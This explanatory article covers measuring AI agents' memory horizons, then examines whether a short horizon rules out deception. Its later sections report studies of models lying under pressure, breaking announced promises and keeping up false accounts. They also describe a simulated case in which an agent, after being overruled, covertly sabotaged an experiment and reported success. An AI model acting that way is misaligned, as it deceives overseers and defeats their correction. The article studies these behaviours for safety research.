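| Actions, reasoning, notes or text summaries | Distance to the latest copy | Distance to the latest copy | Full age |
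| Mark in view | Zero | Zero | Full age |
| Summary vectors | Full age, if the ablation clears them | Full age | Full age |
| Attention layers | Full age, if recomputed from raw tokens | Full age, if taken through every layer | Full age |

Window ablations and gradients underestimate the age of the information in the first two rows because they leave its latest copy in place. Spoofing can also make an ablation overestimate the age, and slow modes can do the same to a gradient.

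A probe overstates a fact's age when the environment keeps supplying the fact, as in the earlier example of a bit displayed in every observation. If the agent has reworded the fact so much that the probe can't detect it, as may happen with a hint or a broadened note, the probe understates its age.

Finding a fact in an agent's notes doesn't show that the agent uses it. In one test in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the notes retrieved for the agent contained the correct value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

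### A password and a 60-step window

Suppose an agent reads a password at step 1 and writes it in a note at steps 50, 100, 150 and so on, copying each note from the previous one. When it has to enter the password at step 1,020, its latest note is 20 steps old, but it read the password itself 1,019 steps earlier.

Limiting the agent to its last 60 records throughout the episode does not change its behavior. It never has to read back more than 50 steps, the distance from one note to the next, so a window of 51 records is enough. With a window of 50, it would lose the password at step 100 because the first note would have just dropped out of view.

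| Test | Result at step 1,020 | Lag suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the window in every step of a new run | Correct with 51 records or more | 50 |
| Shorten the window only at step 1,020 | Correct with 21 records or more | 20 |
| Differentiate with respect to the input at step 1 | Zero | None |
| Change the password at step 1 and keep the notes | Agent enters the old password | None |
| Probe for the password | Probe succeeds | 1,019 |
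| Change the password at step 1 and let the agent rewrite its notes | Agent enters the new password | 1,019 |

Only the last test shows that the agent's behaviour depends on what happened at step 1. To find out how the information was carried forward, the experimenter can change the password in a single note, say the one at step 500, and let the agent continue from there. If the agent enters the altered password at step 1,020, the information passed through that note.

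### Regenerating the later text or holding it fixed

Let x be the original input, M(x) everything that the agent goes on to write and observe, and Y(x, M) its eventual behaviour. With a replacement input x′, there are three comparisons to make:

- Total effect: Y(x, M(x)) against Y(x′, M(x′))
- Direct effect: Y(x, M(x)) against Y(x′, M(x))
- Relayed effect: Y(x, M(x)) against Y(x, M(x′))

For the password agent, the direct effect is zero and the relayed effect equals the total. In general, the direct and relayed effects need not sum to the total. For example, an agent that refuses to act when the original differs from its note would react fully to a change in either one alone.

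In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) estimated the total and direct effects between sentences in a model's solutions to maths problems. They estimated the total effect by having the model regenerate everything after a sentence, and the direct effect by keeping the text and blocking attention to that sentence. The rank correlation between the two averaged only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Sampling noise lowers these figures, but they suggest that holding the later text fixed is a poor substitute for regenerating it.

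*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used regeneration to make agents forget. In one experiment, a user told the agent to avoid one of two nearly equivalent providers, then revoked that preference. The table shows how often the agent still chose the other provider.

| What the researchers did | Chose the other provider |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Deleted the stored memory record | 100% |
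| Removed the original statement, kept the text derived from it | 80% |
| Removed the statement and regenerated everything after it | 32% |
| Ran the agent without ever showing it the statement | 32% |

The preference raised the rate by 68 percentage points, and 48 of those points remained after the researchers removed its source. The agent did not state the revoked reason in any of these conditions, so checking its output for the reason would have suggested that the agent had forgotten it.

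Regeneration can start from a state saved just before the input arrived, because nothing earlier changes. If the input arrives at step τ of a T-step session, the researcher must recompute T − τ + 1 steps. Yao and colleagues prove that the result matches a run that never received the input, provided that sampling is deterministic or uses the same random numbers, the environment can be restored, and all other observations stay as recorded. The last condition excludes information relayed through the environment. If, without the input, the agent would have changed the environment differently or a person would have replied differently, the researcher needs a live rerun in which later observations can also change.

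A live rerun can overstate memory if the changed run ends up in a different situation from the original, as can happen with an ablated agent. Placing both runs in the same final situation, with their notes intact, removes that difference. Random sampling also makes runs diverge, so the experimenter needs several reruns with the original input for comparison. Choosing an outcome tied to the changed content, such as whether the agent enters the new password, also helps.

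An agent may recover an input after it is removed. Macar and colleagues found that models often restated an idea after the researchers deleted it from their reasoning, so the researchers resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out. When measuring the age of the information an agent uses, researchers can avoid this problem by replacing a fact everywhere the agent could look it up.

### When agents look it up again

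Coding agents often recover deleted information by rereading files. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, studied 9,400 runs in which two agents tried to fix software problems. When the researchers deleted all tool output more than two turns old, one of the agents, Trae, still solved 70 of 100 tasks, against an average of 74.6 with its full history, a difference that was not statistically significant. But its median run was 73% longer, and the share of its file reads that repeated earlier ones rose 4.6-fold.

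In undisturbed runs, when one agent reread something, it had typically last read it six turns earlier; for the other agent, the gap was typically twelve turns. Both gaps are longer than the horizon of about two turns that one would estimate from the success rate alone. When the researchers deleted outputs at random, the agents went back to the deleted ones 1.5 to 5 times as often as to those they still had.

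The agents solved 43 and 59 tasks even when all but their last two turns were deleted entirely. Their edits were still in the files, which probably let them build on work that was no longer in their history.

The text that remains after a deletion also affects how to interpret the result. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, hid observations more than ten turns old but kept the agent's reasoning and actions. The success rate fell significantly in only one of five setups, from 40.4% to 36.4%. The agents could still read the conclusions they had drawn from the hidden observations, so this result doesn't rule out that they used information more than ten turns old.

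In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed agents' reasoning but kept their actions and observations. They looked for later signs that an agent needed its old reasoning, such as working something out again or making a new plan. These signs appeared in 67.3% of cases where a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, and in 36.2% of cases where the agent had already put it into code, files or tool output. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but a controlled test gave a consistent result. Clearing the reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code did not change its final score. When the researchers instead hid feedback the agent had already seen, the agent took an extra step to get it again.

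## Memory horizon, planning horizon and task length

Trae, one of the coding agents that Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues tested, solved 70 of 100 software tasks without access to any tool output more than two turns old. An agent can therefore finish a long task using only recent tool output. People use "long-horizon" to describe both the ability to finish long tasks and the ability to use old information, as well as two other abilities.

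An agent's memory horizon is how far back it uses information. Its planning horizon is the greatest number of steps ahead at which a foreseeable consequence still changes its present choice. Credit assignment length concerns training. It is the gap between an action and the rewards that show it was right, and a learning method has to bridge that gap. Task length is the amount of work in a job, usually given as the time a skilled person would need. An agent can be long on one of these and short on another:

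| Long on | Short on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Planning | An agent that repeats the symbol from 100 steps ago, when no answer affects anything later |
| Planning | Memory | A chess program that searches 20 moves ahead from the current position |
| Memory | Credit assignment | An agent that recalls an old cue and receives a reward or penalty for every step at once |
| Credit assignment | Memory | An agent that earns points for each step but receives the total only at the end |
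| Planning | Credit assignment | A chess program that has the rules and has never trained |
| Credit assignment | Planning | An agent that learned to collect keys for distant doors and still collects them after the doors have gone |
| Memory | Task length | A language model that quotes one sentence from half a million tokens back |
| Task length | Memory | A coding agent that works from its files and its last few turns |

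Planning needs its own test because, as the key collector shows, training with a distant reward can give an agent a habit that looks like planning. To distinguish the two, an experimenter can keep the history the same, change a future consequence that the agent has the means to foresee, and see whether its choice changes. The discount factor, a training setting that gives later rewards less weight, doesn't show whether an agent plans. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value, but the trained agent may still ignore it.

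### Credit assignment length

Ni and colleagues define credit assignment length with a running total of rewards. Let G_n(H_t, u) be the expected sum of the next n rewards, starting with the present one, if the agent takes action u and then follows its policy π. An action is best if its expected total over the rest of the episode is the highest. The credit assignment length at history H_t is the smallest n at which some best action u* is ahead of every action that isn't best:

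c(H_t; π) = min { n : G_n(H_t, u*) > G_n(H_t, u) for every u that is not best }

A policy's length is the largest value among the histories it meets, and a task's length is the smallest value among its optimal policies.

Suppose an agent can either lose 1 point now and gain 3 points nine steps later, or do nothing and receive 0. The running total for the first option is −1 until the tenth reward raises it to 2, so the credit assignment length is 10.

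The credit assignment length can be very different from how far ahead an agent must look to choose well. Suppose an action earns 1 point now, loses 5 points 50 steps later and earns 10 points 100 steps later, while the alternative earns nothing. The action is better, with a total of 6, and it is ahead from the first reward, so the credit assignment length is 1. But an agent that added up the rewards over only the next 60 steps would get −4 and reject the action.

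The Passive and Active T-mazes differ in credit assignment length but not in memory length. In both, the agent receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule in the corridor, and it earns 1 point for reaching the correct goal at the last step, T. In the passive version, every mistake immediately reduces the agent's reward, so the credit assignment length is 1, while the memory length is T.

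In the active version, where the agent must first step left to fetch the cue, the schedule allows time for the detour, so the agent can avoid penalties up to the junction whether it first goes left or right. The rewards differ only at the last step, where an agent that fetched the cue can earn 1 point and one that has to guess earns 0.5 on average, so the credit assignment length is also T.

Ni and colleagues trained each kind of agent ten times, with a context that covered the whole episode. The transformers recalled the cue over 1,500 steps in the Passive T-maze, but both they and the LSTMs failed the Active T-maze at 250 steps. The transformers had enough memory for that length, and their returns were above zero, so they were reaching the junction but had not learned to fetch the cue.

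Transformers beat the LSTMs in the Active T-maze at medium delays of around 100 steps, and extra layers improved their results up to about that length. Four layers were no better than two, and extra layers did not solve the long mazes. These were small networks trained with standard reinforcement learning, so the result applies to that way of learning and doesn't establish the limits of transformers in general.

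The 1,500-step result also depends on the task. In Passive Visual Match, an agent sees a colour, collects apples for a while, and must then go to the door of that colour. When the task required more than 120 steps of memory, the transformers chose correctly only about a third of the time, close to chance, although they collected many more apples than the LSTMs. A longer apple phase makes the door a smaller share of the total reward, so the agent has less incentive to learn to remember the colour.

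Many older tests combine the demands of memory and credit assignment. Ni and colleagues classify Bakker's T-maze as requiring both over long spans, so an agent that fails it may lack memory or may never have connected its actions with the reward.

### Retaining information and overwriting it

Remembering information for a long time is useful only while that information is still true. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) joined T-mazes end to end. Each corridor begins with a new cue that makes the previous one useless, so the agent has to overwrite one bit repeatedly.

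The comparison included an LSTM, a transformer that caches earlier states (GTrXL), and two designs with structured memories. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) stores traces that decay exponentially. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) learns which parts of its memory to strengthen or weaken. The table gives each agent's success rate when corridor lengths varied randomly between 1 and 10 steps.

| Agent | 1 corridor | 3 corridors | 5 corridors | 10 corridors |
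|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FFM | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SHM | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| GTrXL | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| No memory | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With one corridor, which tests retention alone, FFM ties with the LSTM. With three, it never succeeds.

Relying on an outdated cue can't fully explain that zero. An agent that always followed the first cue would get the first turn right and each later turn right half the time, so it would finish three corridors in 25% of episodes. FFM may also have had trouble with the varying lengths. Even the agent without memory, which could have scored 0.50 in a single corridor by guessing, scored only 0.24.

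When every corridor was 10 steps long, FFM finished three- and five-corridor courses every time and ten-corridor courses 73% of the time. With a fixed length, the right cue is always the same age when the agent reaches the junction, so the agent can succeed by using only information from that one lag. With random lengths, it has to use the latest cue, however old it is.

The LSTM succeeded in the most tests of generalization, followed by a GRU, while a plain recurrent network without gates succeeded in few. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that the LSTM did best because of its learned forget gate. But no agent could update its memory selectively. All of them, including the LSTM, scored zero on a second task, in which the agent had to keep track of three coloured cubes that sometimes jumped to new places on a grid. This required changing one entry in memory while preserving the others.

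GTrXL did little better than chance even in a single short corridor, where Ni and colleagues' transformers had no difficulty. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute GTrXL's poor performance to unstable training when rewards are rare.

Ranking agents by memory horizon would place some poor performers above better ones. In ten-step corridors, a perfect agent needs a cue from about ten steps earlier. An agent whose turns still depend on the previous corridor's cue has a horizon roughly twice as long, and that dependence makes it perform worse.

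### More history and less cooperation

Accurate records can also make an agent behave worse. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of a language model play repeated games in which each player can gain by exploiting the others, but all do better if they cooperate. They used seven open models and four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with two or three players and up to 500 rounds. The prompt gave the probability of another round, such as 99%. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from 0 to 80.

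More history lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The 18 include every combination that did not stay at or above 95% cooperation, and the size of the drop varies widely. The table shows cooperation rates for some of the combinations.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Public Goods | 0.0% | 75.4% | 4.0% |
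| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 1.4% | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

Cooperation was also low when players saw no history, since they couldn't reward or punish what the others had done. In most of the affected combinations, cooperation peaked when players could see five rounds or fewer.

In the Trust Game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of history in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The number of rounds had not changed, so the players' choices depended on the content of records more than two rounds old.

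As the history grew, cooperation usually fell less when the models did not write out their reasoning. In the game with the largest difference between the two conditions, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it, at the same history length of 80 rounds.

Liu and colleagues argue that long histories make models think less about the future. As evidence, they report that training Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods game raised its cooperation rate with 80 rounds of history to between 95.9% and 100% in all four games. However, 98% of the reasoning selected for training ended in a decision to cooperate, so the training may have taught cooperation directly.

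Varying the chance of another round would test the planning horizon better. Suppose each player earns 3 points a round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. If the other player never forgives a defection, defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. The game lasts 99 more rounds on average if the chance of another is always 99%, but only 0.11 if it is always 10%. Given the same history, a player that looks ahead should cooperate in the first case and defect in the second, while one that just continues the pattern in the history would make the same move in both.

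### METR's time horizon

The best-known "horizon" in AI is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time that people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, averages the times of those who succeed, and fits a curve to the model's results. With t as the human time, the curve has the form

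p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, b sets how steeply it falls, and h is the time horizon. At t = h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

The 2025 paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold rise per year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

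The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR's update also added much longer tasks, and Faisal notes that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

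METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how hard a task is, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A time horizon of a working week therefore doesn't mean that a model works or remembers for a week. The measure also excludes work that people could easily divide among themselves. Searching ten million words for one sentence is therefore not a long task, though a model that did it in a single context would need a very long memory horizon.

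METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that can be understood only by knowing what was tried earlier. This work requires information from the past, but the agent can get it from files, notes and test results.

Context length has also grown more slowly than task time horizons. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted a million tokens in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra accepted 1.1 million in September. At METR's current rate, time horizons more than triple in six months. Context length is only an upper limit on memory horizon, though, and models did get better at using their context over the same period.

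Models can do only shorter tasks when they can't reason in writing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without written reasoning on 43 benchmarks. Models such as GPT-5.5 reached 50% success on questions that take people about three minutes. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable with METR's. The short horizon isn't a measure of memory either, because written reasoning gives a model more computation as well as a place to store results.

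### Predictions from a memory measurement

Suppose an agent's policy memory length is 60 in every situation it meets, and it has no way to leave itself notes. Any two histories that match over the last 60 steps then lead to the same action probabilities. The agent will therefore have to guess which way to turn in a T-maze with a 100-step corridor, and it will be unable to follow an instruction from 100 steps ago unless something repeats it.

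An agent with a short memory horizon can still pursue a goal over longer periods. A chess program that reads only the current position plays for checkmate from the first move to the last, because its goal is built in and the board shows its progress.

Other predictions require other experiments:

| Prediction | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent can't respond directly to events older than its horizon | A worst-case window ablation in the same kinds of situation |
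| A different event long ago would have led to different behaviour now | Replacing the event and letting the agent redo everything after it |
| The agent will drop information that is out of date | Changing the facts partway through an episode |
| The agent takes distant consequences into account | Changing those consequences while the history stays the same |
| Training will teach the agent an action that pays off late | Training with longer delays while the demand on memory stays the same |
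| The agent can finish a job of a given length | Giving it jobs of that length |

When an agent fails a long task, supplying the missing information can show whether memory was the problem. In a T-maze, displaying the cue at the junction should help an agent that forgot it turn the right way. It would also help an agent that never learned to fetch the cue, so telling the two apart requires a second test that starts the agent at the cue, as the Passive T-maze does. For a coding agent, the equivalent of displaying the cue is providing an accurate summary of everything it has tried. If the agent still fails with that summary, extending its memory is unlikely to help.

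## What a memory horizon says about deception

Researchers might also want to predict from a memory measurement whether an agent can deceive people. Deception here means leading someone to believe something that the agent's own information contradicts. The argument from memory horizon to deception has three premises:

1. Some deception depends on particular past facts, such as what the agent said, to whom, and who was watching.
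2. An agent whose behaviour doesn't depend on anything older than k steps can't adjust its behaviour to older facts.
3. Researchers can measure a memory horizon well enough to show that an agent has this limit.

If all three are true, a horizon of k steps rules out any deception that depends on facts older than that. A weaker conclusion is that an agent deserves a closer look if it uses much older information than its task requires.

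DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, gives the main reason for the first premise. An agent that deceives people over several stages of a plan has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told them. As early evidence, DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 deceived about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But the scratchpad also gave the model extra computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

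The evidence on people is mixed too. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* describes an experiment in which participants with better working memory seemed more reliable to others. It also describes results in which working memory did not correlate with effective lying.

The second premise follows from the mathematics of information. Let F be an old fact, W the agent's last k steps and U its present answer. If the agent computes U from W alone, then

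I(U; F) ≤ I(W; F)

so the answer can't reveal more about the fact than the window does. Suppose an agent told an inspector that a missing crate was in one of eight places, which it picked at random. If that statement has left the window and nothing in the window hints at it, the agent will name the same place again with a probability of 1/8. If it invented three such details, it will repeat all three correctly once in 512 attempts.

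| Form of deception | Old information it needs | Does a short horizon rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Denying every accusation | None | No |
| Lying because the present prompt rewards it | None | No |
| Repeating a detail invented at random | The detail | Yes |
| Telling different people different stories | Who heard which story | Yes |
| Misbehaving once an observer has left | Whether the observer left | Yes, unless the present input shows it |

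### Lies that need no memory

Training can leave a tendency to deceive in an agent's weights, and the agent can then work out each lie from scratch using its current input. DeChant's example is an agent that always denies having done anything wrong.

Many of the lies that researchers have recorded are responses to the current prompt. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether language models lie under pressure from a prompt. Most leading models scored well on tests of truthfulness but showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure, and larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is more likely than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that asks it to assert something it knows is false, when it judges the harm to be low. The card also reports that monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception. Measuring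 the model's memory horizon would not have predicted the dishonesty Anthropic found.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested broken promises directly. Five copies of a language model played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and then acted. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally and so have a reason to order the expensive meal. In this game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its announcement every time in the first round, when it had no history, and 6% of the time in the second.

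In the games with the most broken promises, agents had already written the deviation into their private plans in over 90% of cases. They wrote those plans in the same round as they acted, so this kind of premeditation requires very little memory. It may not require much awareness either, since most of the models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) broke promises without recognising in their written reasoning that they were doing so.

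An agent can also avoid having to remember its lies by staying vague, since a vague answer is easier to keep consistent than a specific one. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid discovery. The language model agents mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies, but this rarely helped them win.

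Even a consistent account doesn't prove that an agent remembers a secret. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses twenty questions, in which a model secretly chooses a target and answers yes or no. The model's target can drift from one object to another while every answer stays true of both. To stay consistent, the model needs its earlier answers but not its original choice.

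A defender of the argument can reply that the first premise covers only "some deception". A tendency in the weights can produce the same denial every time, but it can't recover a random detail that the agent gave one person. Lies that need no history are also easier to test for, because the tester can present the tempting situation in a fresh prompt. This reply saves the premise, but it narrows the conclusion to the claim that a short horizon rules out only lies whose details the agent can neither see nor work out again.

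### Keeping up a false account

Experiments on longer interactions show that some models keep up a false account and others soon drop it. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) gave five models 600 questions on trivia, translation and maths, and told them to answer deceptively and stay consistent. After a false answer, the model had to write up to 1,000 tokens on an unrelated topic and then answer a follow-up question that depended on the first.

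With the instruction in its system prompt, OpenAI's o1 lied in 70.5% of its first answers. It lied again in 91.1% of the follow-ups, and 75.4% of those second lies agreed with the first. Multiplying these rates, o1 kept up a consistent lie on about 48% of the questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B lied more often at first, in 80% to 99% of answers, but they lied again in only 7% to 8% of follow-ups and kept up a consistent lie on at most 5% of the questions.

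About 1,000 tokens is well within these models' context windows, so a short context can't explain the difference. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble combining the instruction to deceive with their earlier answer. These are older models, and they lied on instruction, so the results show their ability to deceive rather than whether they would choose to.

In Shi and colleagues' games, the agents received no instruction to lie. The table shows how often they broke their announcements.

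| Model and game | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90–100% | 90–100% throughout |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% in the second, then 12–28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | Falls to 41% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, Weakest Link | 72% | Falls to 10% |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | Rises to 33–38% by the fifth |

The same model can therefore persist in one game and stop in another. Past outcomes probably caused some of these changes, since the agents saw every announcement, action and payoff after each round. But Claude's sharp drop in the Diner's Dilemma required only one round of history. A broken announcement isn't always exploitative. In that game, Llama usually announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, which left every player better off than if all had ordered the expensive one.

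In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models a sequence of 14 linked consulting tasks. A second model supervised the work and could send it back, with up to three attempts per task. Random events, such as an investor's deadline, added pressure. A third model then read the whole record and marked deceptive steps. Over 20 runs per model, the share of steps it marked as deceptive ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for DeepSeek V3-0324.

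To test how much the long record mattered, Xu and colleagues also had the auditor judge only the step right after each event. With the whole record, the auditor found 7.1% more cases, or about seven more for every 100 found the short way. At most 12.6% of these extra cases, fewer than one in those seven, were omissions or delayed misstatements that came several turns after the event. On these figures, most of the deception was visible close to the event that prompted it, although Xu and colleagues call the delayed part substantial.

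An auditor may need a long record to detect deception even if the deceiving agent didn't use one. If an agent forgets its earlier claim and invents a new one that contradicts it, only a reader of the whole record can see the contradiction. The agent's short memory would then increase the number of cases the auditor flags.

How long an agent must keep a lie consistent also depends on the listener's memory. The supervisor in *LH-Deception* kept recent exchanges word for word and summarised older ones. If a summary leaves out a detail, the agent can contradict it without the supervisor noticing, so an agent with a short memory horizon may still deceive a listener who forgets details.

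*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated AI company in which a project lead overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. In one transcript, the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported that the experiment had succeeded. It disclosed what it had done only when the lead later asked whether the run had used the approved settings.

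Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario and hid its interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly in one of 20, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce such failures, partly by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates don't rank the models fairly. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, though not in the transcript above.

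*Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are* (Africa and Pfau, 2026) describes a similar pattern in which models act abashed when caught, then do the same thing again. Africa and Pfau trained models on plausible but false reasoning that the models themselves had produced about who wrote a text. Training on false answers had nearly the same effect on unrelated honesty tests as training on true ones. They suggest that general deception may require persistent private information and repeated success at hiding it. That would support the first premise, but their experiments didn't vary memory.

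### Old facts inside a short window

The second premise concerns how far back an agent reads, but deception depends on which facts reach it. A relay can bring a very old fact into a short window. For example, Lynch and colleagues told a Gemini agent in its instructions that it had worked on the project for two months, but started the session with only a minimal log. The agent read the team's Slack messages, found its own earlier objections, a colleague's doubts and the lead's decision, and then acted on that dispute. The researchers had written the whole history, so the agent had no earlier session to remember, and measuring the network's memory could not have revealed where its motive came from.

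Shi and colleagues' agents also relayed information from round to round. After each round, every agent gave each other player a trust score from 1 to 5 and wrote a short assessment of them, then received both at its next planning stage. If a player broke a promise in the second round, an agent could lower that player's score and carry the lower score forward to the tenth, even if it read only the previous round's notes each time.

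The inequality I(U; F) ≤ I(W; F) still holds when there are relays, because relays work by putting more information about F into the window W. A short horizon is therefore still useful to an investigator, since it means that all the information the agent has about the past is in its last k steps. Reading those steps may reveal the old fact, but text can also carry a fact's influence without stating it.

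It is safer to change the second premise to cover any route by which an old fact might reach the agent. Showing that the revised premise holds requires a live rerun with the old fact replaced, not just a window ablation. An agent that passes this test at every lag beyond k can't be maintaining a story that depends on details older than k.

### Showing that a horizon is short

It is harder to show that an agent doesn't use old information than to show that it does, because one clear example establishes use, while ruling it out requires covering every situation the agent might meet. Averages can hide a rare dependence, gradients can miss a cue latched in memory, and the Temporal Range metric of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues covers only the recorded runs.

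Replacing old facts and rerunning the agent avoids the problem with gradients, but it can still miss behaviour that rarely occurs. If a tester does this in n independent episodes and the agent's behaviour never changes, the 95% upper confidence limit on how often it would change is about 3/n. With 1,000 episodes, the limit is 0.3%, so an agent that handles 100,000 conversations a day could still use the old fact in 300 of them.

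Even lower rates can matter. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model took unwanted actions to finish the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A tester would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that occurs in 0.01% of them.

These calculations assume that the test episodes resemble the ones the agent will encounter in use. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) shows that training can teach a model a behaviour that appears only at a late turn of a conversation, largely regardless of the conversation's length.

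A tester only needs to know the agent's horizon in situations where deception would benefit the agent, and can build those situations deliberately. The test can then include many cases that would otherwise be rare, although the tester still has to think of them.

The other reply is to impose a horizon instead of measuring one. If a developer gives the agent only its last k steps and recomputes its internal state from them each time, no older information can pass through the network, however rare the situation. The third premise is then true by design. But the agent also loses old information it needs for honest work, and it can still receive old facts through notes and other relays. A measured horizon supports only the weaker claim that the agent showed no use of older facts in the situations researchers tried.

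### When a horizon is longer than expected

The weaker half of the argument is that an unexpectedly long horizon is a warning sign of deception. Leading language models can retrieve passages from hundreds of thousands of tokens back, so a long horizon is expected in them and can't distinguish deceptive models from honest ones. Smaller agents often react to old observations they don't need, as the agents in fully visible video games did.

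Suppose that 1% of agents are deceptive and all of these show unexplained use of old information, but so do 30% of the harmless ones. The share of flagged agents that are deceptive is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.30) = 3.3%

The warning more than triples the original probability, but about 97% of the flagged agents are still harmless. To learn more, an investigator has to find out which old facts affect an agent's answers. Sensitivity to an old record of who was watching is more worrying than sensitivity to an old weather report.

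An honest agent also needs old facts to report accurately what it did. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to confess when it had broken rules. In 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half of the times it misbehaved. It could do so because its own response was still in its context. An agent that can't use information from more than k steps ago can't reliably confess to an action it took before then. If it denies that action, it may simply have no record of it.

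### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have measured agents' memory horizons and tested whether those measurements predict deception. In the closest experiment, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) switched one kind of memory on and off (*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*).

Twenty agents, all running GPT-5 mini, competed for resources for up to 40 steps. Each could declare whom it would attack next, and the researchers counted a declaration as a lie if the agent's next action didn't match it. In some runs, the agents also saw a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been. Across about 18,700 declarations, this memory left the overall rate of lying largely unchanged. It did reduce betrayals, in which an agent promised peace and then attacked, but these made up about 0.4% to 2% of declarations.

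Permission to lie had a much larger effect than memory. The agents' declarations were false 44% of the time without permission and 65% with it. Some of the false declarations may have been changes of mind, since an agent that threatened an attack and then decided against it also counted as lying.

The experiment doesn't test the argument because the memory concerned the neighbours' honesty, not the agent's own lies. In every run with declarations, each agent saw its own previous declaration, so it never had to remember what it had said. The summary was also a change to the prompt, and the researchers didn't measure how far back the agents used information.

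Comparing short and long games doesn't isolate memory either. *So Long Sucker*, a forum post, reports experiments from January 2026 with a game in which players must eventually betray their allies. In games of about 17 turns, GPT-OSS 120B won 67% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 9%. In games of about 54 turns, GPT-OSS won 10% and Gemini 90%. The longer games were also more complex, so Gemini may have won more of them by planning better rather than by remembering more.

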